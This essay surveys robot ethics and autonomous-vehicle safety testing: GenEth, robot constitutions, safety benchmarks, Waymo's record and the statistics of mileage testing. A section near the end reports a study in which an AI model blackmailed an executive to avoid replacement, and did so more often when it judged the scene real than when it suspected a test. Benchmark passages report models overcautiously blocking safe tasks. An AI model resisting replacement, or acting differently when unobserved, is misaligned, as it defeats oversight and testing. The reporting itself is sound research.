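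To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The company could satisfy the DMV on the first two by replaying the scenes of 2026 with variations, but the third is open-ended, and nobody has published a standard for it.

At the end of November Waymo was still working on its remedy for closed lanes, and the ban was apparently still in force in early December. The company kept expanding on city streets, and opened its service to teenagers aged 13 and over in six more cities, including Dallas, Houston and Miami, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Teenagers can ride without an adult, so the next large power cut could leave a 13-year-old alone in a stopped car, waiting for someone to respond remotely to the car's request for help.

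## Robots that learn a principle or read a written constitution

Waymo added or reordered rules after its cars had made mistakes. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, hoped to prevent such mistakes. In their plan, ethicists judge a few cases, software works out a principle that fits the judgements, and a robot applies that principle to cases nobody has judged.

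Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, presented software that works out the principle. They argued that a principle learned this way applies beyond the cases it was learned from, so a machine can use it for "provisional determinations about untested cases". They also thought the principle would help to manage unanticipated behavior. If they are right, their robot has more functional morality than Arkin's governor, which could apply only the constraints people had given it.

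### Two reminders in a care home

GenEth represents an action as a row of whole numbers, one for each duty. A positive number means the action satisfies the duty, and a negative number means the action violates it. The ethicist enters two possible actions with their numbers and marks the better one.

Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, imagine a robot that reminds a care-home resident to take his medicine. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later. At this point the medicine would only make him more comfortable, so the robot accepts the delay. When it reminds him again, he ignores it, although a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in much pain. This time the robot tells a nurse. The story has no scores, so these are invented:

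| Duty | First reminder: accept delay | First reminder: tell nurse | Second reminder: accept delay | Second reminder: tell nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect his autonomy | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Do good | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Prevent harm | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

GenEth subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's in each case. The differences are 2, −2 and 0 for the first reminder, and −2, 2 and 2 for the second.

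The software starts with a rule so loose that every action counts as at least as good as every other. It then raises the minimum difference for each duty until the rule rejects both of the ethicists' judgements when they are turned around. If the rule now also rejects a correct judgement, GenEth adds an alternative clause to let that one back in. From these two cases it could arrive at the following:

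A is at least as good as B if (autonomy difference ≥ −1 AND harm difference ≥ −1) OR harm difference ≥ 1

In plain terms, the robot respects the resident's wishes unless doing so would allow clearly more harm. The rule does not mention medicine, so it can apply to other situations. If the same man were unsteady on his feet and told the robot not to fetch anyone, the scores might match those of the second reminder, and the robot would fetch a nurse. This is an advantage over a list of situations, which would cover this case only if someone had entered it.

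But somebody or something has to produce the scores. The Andersons tried a prototype on a Nao, the small humanoid that Winfield's group also used. A human overseer entered when the medicine was due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The software then adjusted the scores as the hours passed. So a person had already picked out the facts that mattered, which Dennett's robots had failed to do. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) describes later virtual and physical versions.

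### How far the ethicists agreed

The Andersons used the GenEth software to learn principles for medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They then gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions and compared their answers with the software's. The answers matched in 123 of 140 cases, or 88 percent, and on every question a majority of the ethicists gave the same answer as the software.

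This is weaker evidence about untested cases than it first appears. About 60 percent of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from, and it builds each principle to fit those cases. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the software every time. The other four agreed with it 95 times out of 112, or 85 percent. The new questions could also be close to the cases GenEth had learned from. One asked about a driver slightly over the speed limit, when GenEth had already learned from a case with a driver far over it.

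Anderson and Anderson thought they could raise the score by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer, but nobody points out those features to a robot working in a care home.

### A duty missing from the list

In the Andersons' story, the robot explains to the resident why it cannot accept another delay. His friends might be listening, and the explanation might reveal an illness he has kept from them. Confidentiality is not one of the three duties, so explaining aloud and taking him aside would get the same scores, and the Andersons' design would let the robot choose either.

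GenEth has a way to discover missing duties, which is perhaps the best idea in the project. If two cases have identical scores but the ethicist judges them differently, the software reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then name a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a wider range of scores. This works well while an ethicist is training the software, but no ethicist is present in the care home to judge a new case, so the software has no contradiction to report.

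Even a complete list of duties does not guarantee an answer. GenEth learned from six driving cases when a car should take over from its driver. In the principle it produced, which Anderson and Anderson published, one action is preferable to another if it scores at least 1 higher on either staying in lane or preventing imminent harm to people. If one action scores higher on the first duty and the other on the second, each is therefore preferable to the other.

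Suppose a driver crosses the lane line to get around someone lying in the road. Steering the car back scores better on staying in lane, and leaving the driver alone scores better on preventing harm. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other, although it gives the right answer in all six training cases. Entering this case would force GenEth to add a condition to the clause about lanes. The Andersons expected that more cases would refine the principle, but someone has to think of those cases before they can be entered.

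### Would a safe robot be enough?

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins doubted that anyone should build robots of this kind. In 2018 they argued that if the purpose is to prevent harm, the issue is safety rather than moral agency. They opposed further development of moral machines for sale. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, including Winfield and both Andersons, quoted their arguments and answered them one by one.

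The critics' position is strongest in novel situations, because that is when a moral robot is hardest to predict. A factory arm that stops when someone crosses its light beam will also stop in an unfamiliar scene, but a robot that weighs duties may do something nobody expected. For example, a robot using GenEth's driving principle could do so when a driver swerves around a person.

Ben Byford, one of those who replied, pointed out that a machine with only safety features may do nothing in a situation its code does not cover. Doing nothing is sometimes harmful, as it would be for the man who is about to be in pain. The Andersons added that the best action may involve a little harm. A robot looking after a young child might rightly push him over to stop him from running in front of a car.

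Adam Poulsen suggested a compromise, using the example of a powered wheelchair. The wheelchair respects an impatient user's independence by letting them take the controls, but locks them out when a collision is near. The fixed safety rule always outranks the ethical choice, so the harm the ethical part can do is limited and fairly predictable. This seems right for most days, but in a fire the user may need to use the wheelchair to push a chair out of the doorway, and the safety rule would prevent this.

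Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, calls an agent "ethically complete" if it can deal ethically with every situation, including those its designer did not anticipate. He thinks novel situations will be difficult for systems that use rules fixed in advance. The wheelchair uses such rules, and so does the Andersons' robot once it has learned its principle.

### Rules in plain language

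Describing a scene with a few numbers leaves out most of what a person would notice. Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words, can use much more of it. They can also work with rules written as ordinary sentences. In 2009, roboticists who were asked about Asimov's laws said they could not program laws that were in English.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "constitution" for a list of rules of behavior in natural language. An engineer puts the list at the start of a prompt, and the model answers whether a proposed instruction violates the rules.

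The team, at Google DeepMind, had software write most of its constitutions, as follows:

1. It takes an ordinary photograph of a home or office, from a robot's camera or one worn by a person.
2. A vision-language model proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator makes it.
3. The model writes several contexts for the new picture, and desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each. Grasping the chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table.
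4. It writes rules against the undesirable instructions, for example never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.

Thousands of such rules overlap, so another program keeps a rule only if the constitution does not already cover it and it causes no ethical conflict. A language model then invents a situation in which a rule gives a bad result and amends the rule to deal with it, repeating this until it finds no more such situations. For instance, a robot following Asimov's first law might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The model therefore adds that the robot should minimise harm.

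This automates what Hart thought rule-makers could not do, which is to look at future cases before fixing the rule. A language model will generate many more cases than a design team would in an afternoon. These might well have included a truce, which Arkin's published prohibitions did not cover. But any situation the model does not generate remains unmodelled.

One of the generated constitutions includes a rule that the robot should seek guidance from human supervisors in unfamiliar situations. Like a car's request for remote assistance, this rule helps only if the robot recognises that the situation is unfamiliar.

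Open texture is also a problem for rules written in plain language. Sermanet and colleagues had the model watch a kitchen table over a video call and judge instructions as they were given. It correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. In another session it objected to cutting a banana, because its constitution protected fragile items and it classed the banana as fragile. The team concluded that no constitution is perfect and that a model needs common sense to interpret its rules.

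### What the ASIMOV scores measure

To compare constitutions, the team built a set of test questions called ASIMOV. Some use the altered photographs. Others are based on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, which a language model turned into short scenarios, such as a man slicing carrots without the guard on his slicer. A third group contains moral dilemmas, many from science fiction. People labelled 1,140 of the 2,273 evaluation instructions as desirable or not. A model's score is the share of its answers that match the labels, so guessing would get about half right.

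Each constitution went through the test twice. In the second round, the prompt included an instruction to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying the constitution. The scores below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
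| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good person" rule, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline score of 84.3 percent is an average of the two rounds. In the normal round, the longest constitution raised the score by only about four points over having none, and a text of 929 characters did better than one of nearly 300,000. Even that gain is uncertain, because the model without a constitution had to answer whether the instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question.

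Long constitutions helped far more in the second round. A rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" keeps its meaning when the model's idea of good has changed, unlike "do what a good person would do." The swapped prompt resembles the minus sign that made Vanderelst and Winfield's helper aggressive, so the result is useful for understanding tampering, but it applies only if whoever tampers with the model leaves the constitution alone.

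Revising a constitution did not always improve it. Five rounds of amendments raised the average for one set of 32 rules from 68.7 to 80.6 percent, but ten rounds lowered the average for Asimov's laws. Evidently, an amendment that fixes one imagined case can make a rule worse in others.

### From naming a danger to handling it

The successor to this test, ASIMOV-2.0, requires more than yes-or-no answers. For *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) wrote 319 text scenarios, generated 287 short videos and 164 images, and tested the leading models of September 2025. The top three models identified the most likely injury in a text scenario 92.3 percent of the time on average. They were worse at judging how a proposed action would change the risk, where the best scores were around 74 percent.

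Models had even more trouble with pictures. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 percent lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 percent lower. The image tests measured whether a model could respect a robot's physical limits. For example, a model might be told that the robot cannot lift more than 20 kilograms and asked to point to the objects the robot can safely pick up. Depending on the model, between 38.6 and 75 percent of the answers included an object that broke the limit.

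Jindal and colleagues also asked for the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury in each video. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56 percent of the videos. Half a second may determine whether a robot catches a pan that a child pulls off the stove.

Those models are now more than a year old. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested sixteen newer models on 1,092 tasks with a single picture and 540 with a sequence of pictures, and offered a more realistic choice of responses. A model could go ahead, refuse, ask a question, or go ahead with precautions. In the sequences, it could also recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a person.

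An answer counted as correct only if the model selected the right response, identified the danger and proposed a workable next step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did all three in 61.5 percent of the sequences and 56.1 percent of the single pictures. On the single pictures, it selected the right response in 72.6 percent of tasks and also identified the danger in 69.6 percent. So once it had selected the right response, it usually understood the danger, but it had more trouble working out what to do about it.

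Most of its mistakes were overcautious. On single pictures, it restricted 49.2 percent of the tasks that were safe to carry out. It went ahead without a safety measure in only 4.6 percent of the tasks that needed one. In the sequences, it called for a person in 22.2 percent of the failures it could have fixed alone. Overcautious mistakes are better than unsafe ones if people have time to respond, but they may not when many machines request help at once, as Waymo's did during a power cut.

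Cui and colleagues also trained two small models on 40,000 examples. The larger one's score on sequences rose from 13.1 to 27.4 percent, and it no longer tried to recover alone when it needed a person. But the overall score does not show that it handed over 55.6 percent of the failures it could have fixed, up from 7.1 percent, and restricted 71.9 percent of the safe tasks.

The scores have limitations. A video generator produced all the scenes, and another model, GPT-5, graded the explanations, although it agreed with human graders more than 90 percent of the time. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 50.3 percent on the single-picture tasks with the pictures and 32.3 percent with the instructions alone, so much of what it got right may have depended on the wording of the instructions rather than on the scene.

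### Finishing the task unsafely

A model that answers well about a picture may still act badly over several steps. In July 2026, *SAFERELBENCH* (Yang, Li and colleagues) tested this with seven models in a household simulator. At each step, a model received a view of the room and chose one action, such as opening a cupboard or placing one object on another. A program checked whether the model had made the scene safe before each risky action.

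Suppose a robot has to move a tray with a glass standing on it. It may knock the glass off unless it removes the glass first. A test based only on the tray's final position would pass the robot either way.

In 248 of the 507 tasks, the danger came from one object being on, in or near another. The models completed 52 to 73 percent of these tasks, but completed only 16 to 40 percent of the 248 safely. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate on both measures, but it took an unsafe step in nearly half of the tasks it completed, even though it had been instructed to put special emphasis on safety.

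Most models did much better on comparison tasks without such arrangements, completing between 83 and 94 percent. Yang and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of objects causes much of the difficulty. This is consistent with the results for tasks with one object on or near another, but the evidence for objects inside containers is mixed. GPT-5.4 was safe in 34 percent of the container tasks with the hazardous arrangement and only 3 percent of the comparison tasks. The comparison tasks also had other dangers, so they did not isolate the effect of the arrangement.

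More detailed safety advice in the prompt helped some models, but others finished fewer tasks with it. A model can apparently be given the right warning and still fail to put its actions in the right order.

None of these tests used a physical robot:

| Test | What the models did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV | Judged instructions, from text and altered photographs | 84.3% average for the best constitution |
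| ASIMOV-2.0 | Answered questions about text and generated pictures and videos | Broke the robot's physical limits in 38.6% to 75% of answers |
| EmbodiSafety | Selected and explained a response to generated pictures | Best model fully correct in 56.1% and 61.5% |
| SafeRelBench | Selected actions in a simulated home | 16% to 40% of tasks finished safely |

In SafeRelBench, the simulator carried out each action perfectly, so no gripper slipped and no camera was dirty. It also left out people, the hardest part of a real home. On the other hand, a model with a real robot could look again, move closer or try something gently, which a set of still pictures does not allow. Because of these differences, the scores are not estimates of how often a robot would hurt someone, but they are better evidence of which part of the job is weakest. That part seems to be acting on a danger the model has already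 recognised.

### Common sense or a separate check

A model that has learned enough about the world might not need a constitution or any other safety layer. ASIMOV gives this view some support, since Gemini 1.5 Pro did nearly as well without a constitution as with the best one in the normal round. A constitution also depends on the model's common sense, as the banana example showed.

Sermanet and colleagues decided against relying only on the model's common sense. Models differ in what they have learned, and the small, fast ones that suit robots may lack safety knowledge. People can also read a constitution, argue about it and change it, which they cannot do with a model's common sense. They may need to change it to suit the workplace, since a factory might want its robots to freeze whenever someone comes near, while a hospital needs robots that keep working around people.

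They proposed a separate "safety brain", a guarded module that checks every command on its way from the main model to the robot's body. Arkin's governor sat similarly between the controller and the weapon. They did not build the module, but they tested the checking step on seven driving scenes in which earlier researchers had tricked a model into giving a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian. A second model caught five of the seven commands. It caught all seven when the prompt made it reason step by step and reminded it that the scene was real. When an extended version of Asimov's laws was added to that prompt, it caught only five. Seven scenes are too few to rank the methods, but they do show that a second check can help.

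How much it helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. If both use the same camera and had similar training, both may mistake a bottle of cleaning fluid for juice and fail together, as the Tornado's safeguards did.

A checker can also be too strict. One that restricted safe tasks as often as Claude Opus 5.5 did in EmbodiSafety would block about half of a household robot's ordinary chores, and the owner would soon look for a way to switch the checker off.

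Simpler layers avoid the shared mistakes because they do not interpret the scene. A limit on speed or gripping force works the same whether the robot has recognised a hand or mistaken it for a sponge. The wheel check that stopped the Cruise taxi was a layer of this kind. But a force limit cannot keep a robot from serving peanuts to a guest who is allergic to them. A robot in a home needs broad understanding to avoid mistakes like that.

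The current scores give little reason to rely on a robot's understanding alone. The best design is probably a capable model inside fixed physical limits, with a checker that has its own sensors. In Poulsen's wheelchair, the fixed limits already override all other decisions, and his reason for this applies just as well to a robot with a much better model.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this testing assumes that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, researchers put the company's model Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional firm and gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. The model blackmailed the executive 55.1 percent of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent when it wrote that it thought it was in a test.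 The researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written, so the comparison does not prove that the belief caused the difference. No published experiment seems to have shown the same effect in a robot, but robot benchmarks would give a model plenty of clues that it is being tested, since they rely on generated pictures and simulated kitchens. Testers could look for the effect by staging dangers during a robot's normal work and comparing its behavior with its answers in the laboratory.

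## How much testing would show what a robot does in rare situations

In ordinary traffic, there is no test for a driverless car to recognise, so the most direct evidence of how it behaves is how far it has driven without hurting anyone. To estimate safety from miles driven, statisticians usually start by assuming that the car has the same small chance of a harmful event in every mile.

### Three divided by the miles

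Let r be the chance of an event, such as a death, in one mile. The chance of getting through one mile without it is 1 − r, so the chance of getting through n miles is

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

where e is about 2.718 and the approximation is good when r is small. If the car has driven n miles without an event, a high value of r would mean that it had been very lucky. The usual convention is to rule out any r that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The borderline is where e^(−rn) = 0.05, which makes rn equal to the natural logarithm of 20, or almost exactly 3. So with 95 percent confidence,

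r ≤ 3/n

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applied this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even then, the cars would have shown only that they were no worse than the average human driver, and only if nobody had died. If there was one death along the way, the same bound would require about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles for harder questions and for less serious events:

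| What the miles would show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also assumes that the testers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

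*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95 percent confidence" means that a car with a rate above the bound would have had at most a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. It does not mean that the car is 95 percent likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on how good the car seemed before the test. By the paper's method, an assessor who was already 90 percent sure that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death, while one who was only 10 percent sure would need 476 million. Good evidence about the design can therefore replace a lot of driving, but someone has to justify being 90 percent sure before the test.

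### What an update does to the miles

The 3/n rule assumes that the car doesn't change during the test. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that every software update and every change in the car's surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. An August 2025 software update, for example, sent some of Waymo's cars past stopped school buses.

If no experience carries over between software releases, n returns to zero with each one. Waymo's total was 170.7 million driverless miles at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and Waymo reports 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, an increase of nearly four million miles a week. At this pace, the company would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles without changing the software. A release that ran for three weeks would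 cover about 12 million miles. Even if nobody died, those miles would only give an upper bound of 25 deaths per 100 million miles, about 23 times the human rate.

Restarting the mile count from zero for each new version is too strict, because most of the software stays the same. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many additional miles would be needed to show with 95 percent confidence that a new version is no worse than human drivers, if the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old one needs no additional miles. One who is 99 percent sure needs about 19 million, and one who is 80 percent sure needs about 170 million.

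The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles the old version needed, because the assessor had good independent reasons to trust the old version but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. Even a small doubt about an update can therefore add many miles of testing. The school-bus release shows why that doubt is hard to remove, since Waymo presumably thought its new prediction method was an improvement.

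For software that learns from data, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that reusing data from earlier versions is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the learned models well enough. Old evidence also loses value when only the surroundings change. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), an unchanged car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90 percent sure that summer driving is no more dangerous. Even then, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones.

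### Why rare kinds of surprise escape testing

Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and engineers fix each kind of surprise as soon as they see it. In 100 million test miles they will see about 100 surprises. How much the fixes help depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

If there are 10 equally likely kinds of dangerous surprise, each will turn up about ten times. The chance of missing any particular one is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so the engineers will almost certainly find and fix them all. If there are 100,000 equally likely kinds, each turns up once in 100 billion miles. Nearly all of the 100 surprises in the test will be of different kinds, so they will reveal about 0.1 percent of the kinds. After the engineers fix those, the car will meet a dangerous surprise every 1.001 million miles instead of every million.

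Philip Koopman gives a version of this argument in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), in which a billion test miles reveal 1 percent of the 100,000 kinds of situation and are just as little use. He expects real roads to have a "heavy tail", a huge number of situations that are each very rare but together pose a serious risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that test-driving a car and fixing each failure may never make it safe enough, and that the car also needs a way to detect surprises.

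Surprising situations can look ordinary. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop at the first sign, let the pedestrian cross, and then drive on. At the second, it should wait until the worker turns the sign around. Any decent set of training data includes people, poles and stop signs, but it may not include all three together.

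Nobody knows how many kinds of surprise there are, but a test log provides some evidence. The log would be full of repeats if there were ten kinds, while almost every entry would be new if there were 100,000. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a simple estimate for problems of this sort. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly the share of surprises in the log whose kind appears exactly once. Testing can therefore indicate how much of the danger comes from kinds not yet seen, though it can't identify them.

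The estimate depends on how engineers sort the log. They could count the times Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes as one kind of surprise or as several. Most of the company's publicly known problems in 2025 and 2026 were repeats of some sort, which suggests that it still had plenty to gain from ordinary testing and repair. But companies tend to issue recalls after several similar incidents, so the public record probably leaves out many surprises that happened only once.

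Koopman's arithmetic assumes that seeing a situation once is enough to fix it, which is optimistic because, as he notes, retraining a system on a problem may not cure it. It also assumes that each kind of situation needs its own fix, which may be too pessimistic. Olson, a developer whom Tech Brew (2026) interviewed, also thinks it is hopeless to collect every odd situation, but points out that people can reason their way through new ones after about six hours of driving lessons. The driver who stayed behind the police during a traffic break, for example, did not need to have seen one before. If software could reason this way, one improvement might deal with thousands of kinds of situations.

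### Staging the rare situation

A situation that arises once in 100 billion miles may take only an afternoon to stage. In scenario testing, engineers put the software through chosen or generated situations, and the 3/n rule applies to runs instead of miles. If a car handles 300 varied runs of a situation without failing, its failure rate in that situation is at most 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This bound holds only if the runs are a fair sample of the ways the situation occurs on real roads.

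Waymo used this method on fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. It reconstructed the crashes in simulation and replaced one driver at a time with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software does not make the mistakes that kill people in Chandler. It is much weaker evidence about mistakes that human drivers rarely make, such as driving off with a pedestrian under the car, because the test scenes came from crashes that human drivers caused.

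A closed course adds real sensors, brakes and weather. It is safer than a public road but expensive, and Koopman objects that, like simulation, it "only tests things you have thought of". A closed course can also miss problems. For example, Waymo held a session with school buses in an Austin parking lot, but the violations reportedly continued afterwards.

A program can help find situations in which a robot fails. In adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software, a search algorithm controls everything in a driving simulator except the car being tested. At each step it can make a pedestrian pause, speed up or turn, or add an error to a sensor reading. It gains points for bringing the car closer to a collision and loses points for unlikely moves. Over many runs it learns the most probable ways to make the car crash.

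In an invented example, a car hits a pedestrian only if she hesitates at three particular moments, each with a chance of 1 in 100. Random simulation would produce the crash once in a million runs on average, so by the 3/n rule testers would need three million runs to be 95 percent sure of seeing it. If each hesitation brings the car closer to her, the search can find them one after another, in perhaps 300 runs. This advantage depends on near misses to guide the search. There would be none for Waymo's school-bus fault if nothing looked wrong until two rules conflicted.

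The search can also find only failures that the simulator can represent. If the simulated pedestrian disappears when the car hits her, no algorithm will discover that the car might drag her. An exhaustive check like the one on the Bristol robot's engine has the same limit, and it also works only if the modeled world is far smaller.

Because the search is designed to find dangerous situations, the number of crashes it finds can't be used directly as a crash rate. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the crashes. If they make an event 1,000 times more common in simulation than on the road, they count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. But they have to know how common the event is on the road, and nobody knows that for the rarest events.

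Fault injection tests whether the rest of the system copes when one part supplies false data. In one project that Koopman describes, a program altered the messages between a vehicle's components while a separate monitor checked whether the vehicle broke any safety rule. Tests of this type found software that accepted out-of-date readings or failed when the clock jumped backwards. One robot swung its arm dangerously when it received infinity as the angle for a joint. People watching the robot work normally would probably not have found that fault. The method shows what a false reading would do but not how often one will occur, and engineers have to choose which data to falsify.

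### Learning from real traffic

In silent running, the software runs in a car while a person drives. It receives the sensor data and computes what it would do, but does not control the car. Engineers then examine the moments when its output differed from what the driver did. This exposes the software to real streets, including situations nobody thought to stage, without putting anyone at extra risk.

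Engineers still have to work out whether the software or the driver was right. If the software would have braked and the driver did not, a safe outcome suggests that braking was unnecessary. If the driver braked and the software would not have, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same problem for a monitor that can block a car's planned maneuvers. In the paper's invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor interfered needlessly twice and missed a danger twice. A log that recorded only that there were four errors would look the same if all four had been missed dangers. The paper shows that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

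Silent running is also poor at testing sequences of decisions. If the software would have turned left but the driver turns right, testers can't learn from the rest of the trip where the left turn would have led. The Bristol robot that dithered between two rescues might have passed such a test, because each of its decisions was reasonable on its own.

Since the software has to drive at some point, a company can release it in stages, starting with a few cars in easy conditions and expanding only as safe miles accumulate. Suppose it has driven 10 million miles without a serious injury. The 3/n rule puts the rate at no more than 0.3 per million miles, and at that rate another million miles would cause 0.3 serious injuries on average. If each stage adds a tenth of the miles driven so far, and there are still no serious injuries, the expected number at the upper limit stays at 0.3 per stage. Salako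 and Muhammad cite research by Bishop and colleagues that uses a more careful version of this idea.

A small fleet cannot reveal problems that only a large one has, such as hundreds of cars waiting for the same remote staff in a power cut. A stage of a gradual rollout can also end before a rare problem appears. After Waymo's gradual return to freeways in June 2026, about three months passed before the next reported entries into closed lanes. People near the robots have not agreed to take part in the test, as is also true of people nearby when the military tests weapons in combat.

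Monitoring in service continues for as long as the cars drive, so it has the best chance of catching rare situations. Waymo had a correction on every car eight weeks after the first school-bus event that it linked to the August release. But monitoring finds a problem only after the public has been exposed to it. It also requires a record of the event, and a car that does not recognise a stopped school bus may not log that it passed one.

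### Known and unknown hazards

Two standards help companies to organise all this evidence. The older car standard ISO 26262 deals mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 deals with harm from a system that works as its designers intended but is not good enough for the situation. It sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
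| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers test the known hazardous scenarios in area 2 and improve the design, or narrow the operational design domain, until the remaining risk is acceptable. To find the unknown hazardous scenarios in area 3, they have to explore with random simulation, long road trials and monitoring. Each discovery moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2, and a successful repair moves it to area 1. The conflict between Waymo's rules about school buses and priority vehicles was in area 3 when the company released the software in August 2025. It moved to area 2 in October, when engineers found it.

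California's phrase "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios" corresponds to areas 2 and 3. A company can list the scenarios in area 2, but it has to estimate the risk in area 3 from indirect evidence, such as how often testing still finds something new. If the tail is as heavy as Koopman thinks, that rate will hardly fall, however long the company tests.

UL 4600, a standard whose drafting Koopman led, requires a safety case, in which the developer states its claims about safety, gives the evidence for each and explains why that evidence is sufficient. The standard also includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the developer must consider, and it requires an independent assessment. It sets no minimum mileage and no pass mark for driving.

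The standard also requires measurements that would show if a claim has become false. If a company claims that its cars stay stopped for school buses, it could count how often a car moves while a bus has its stop arm out. One such event contradicts the claim, and the company then has to change the car or the claim. This requirement seems the most useful part of the standard for unmodelled situations, because it assumes that the safety case will sometimes be wrong.

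A safety case can still be convincing but wrong. Waymo says it evaluates every new configuration against acceptance criteria before release and uses a safety case to explain why its system is safe enough, but it still released the August software. An outside assessor can spot a weak argument but may be no better than the company at thinking of a scenario the safety case leaves out.

### Waymo's crash record

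The strongest reply to all these doubts is that Waymo's cars have crashed far less than people do. The company's latest comparison covers its 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% fewer |
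| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury at an intersection, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports in the same areas, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis, and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed papers. An earlier comparison found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The reduction has stayed about the same while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold. Most of the miles are recent, so this is some evidence that later software was not much worse overall, even though Waymo pools the results from all its software releases.

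Critics mostly object to which human drivers the robotaxis are compared with. Koopman (2023) told a congressional hearing that the average American road death rate includes drunk and distracted drivers, people without seat belts, and cars too old to have modern safety features. He thinks a new robotaxi should have to be safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. He also warns that companies have an incentive to choose a baseline that makes their cars look safer.

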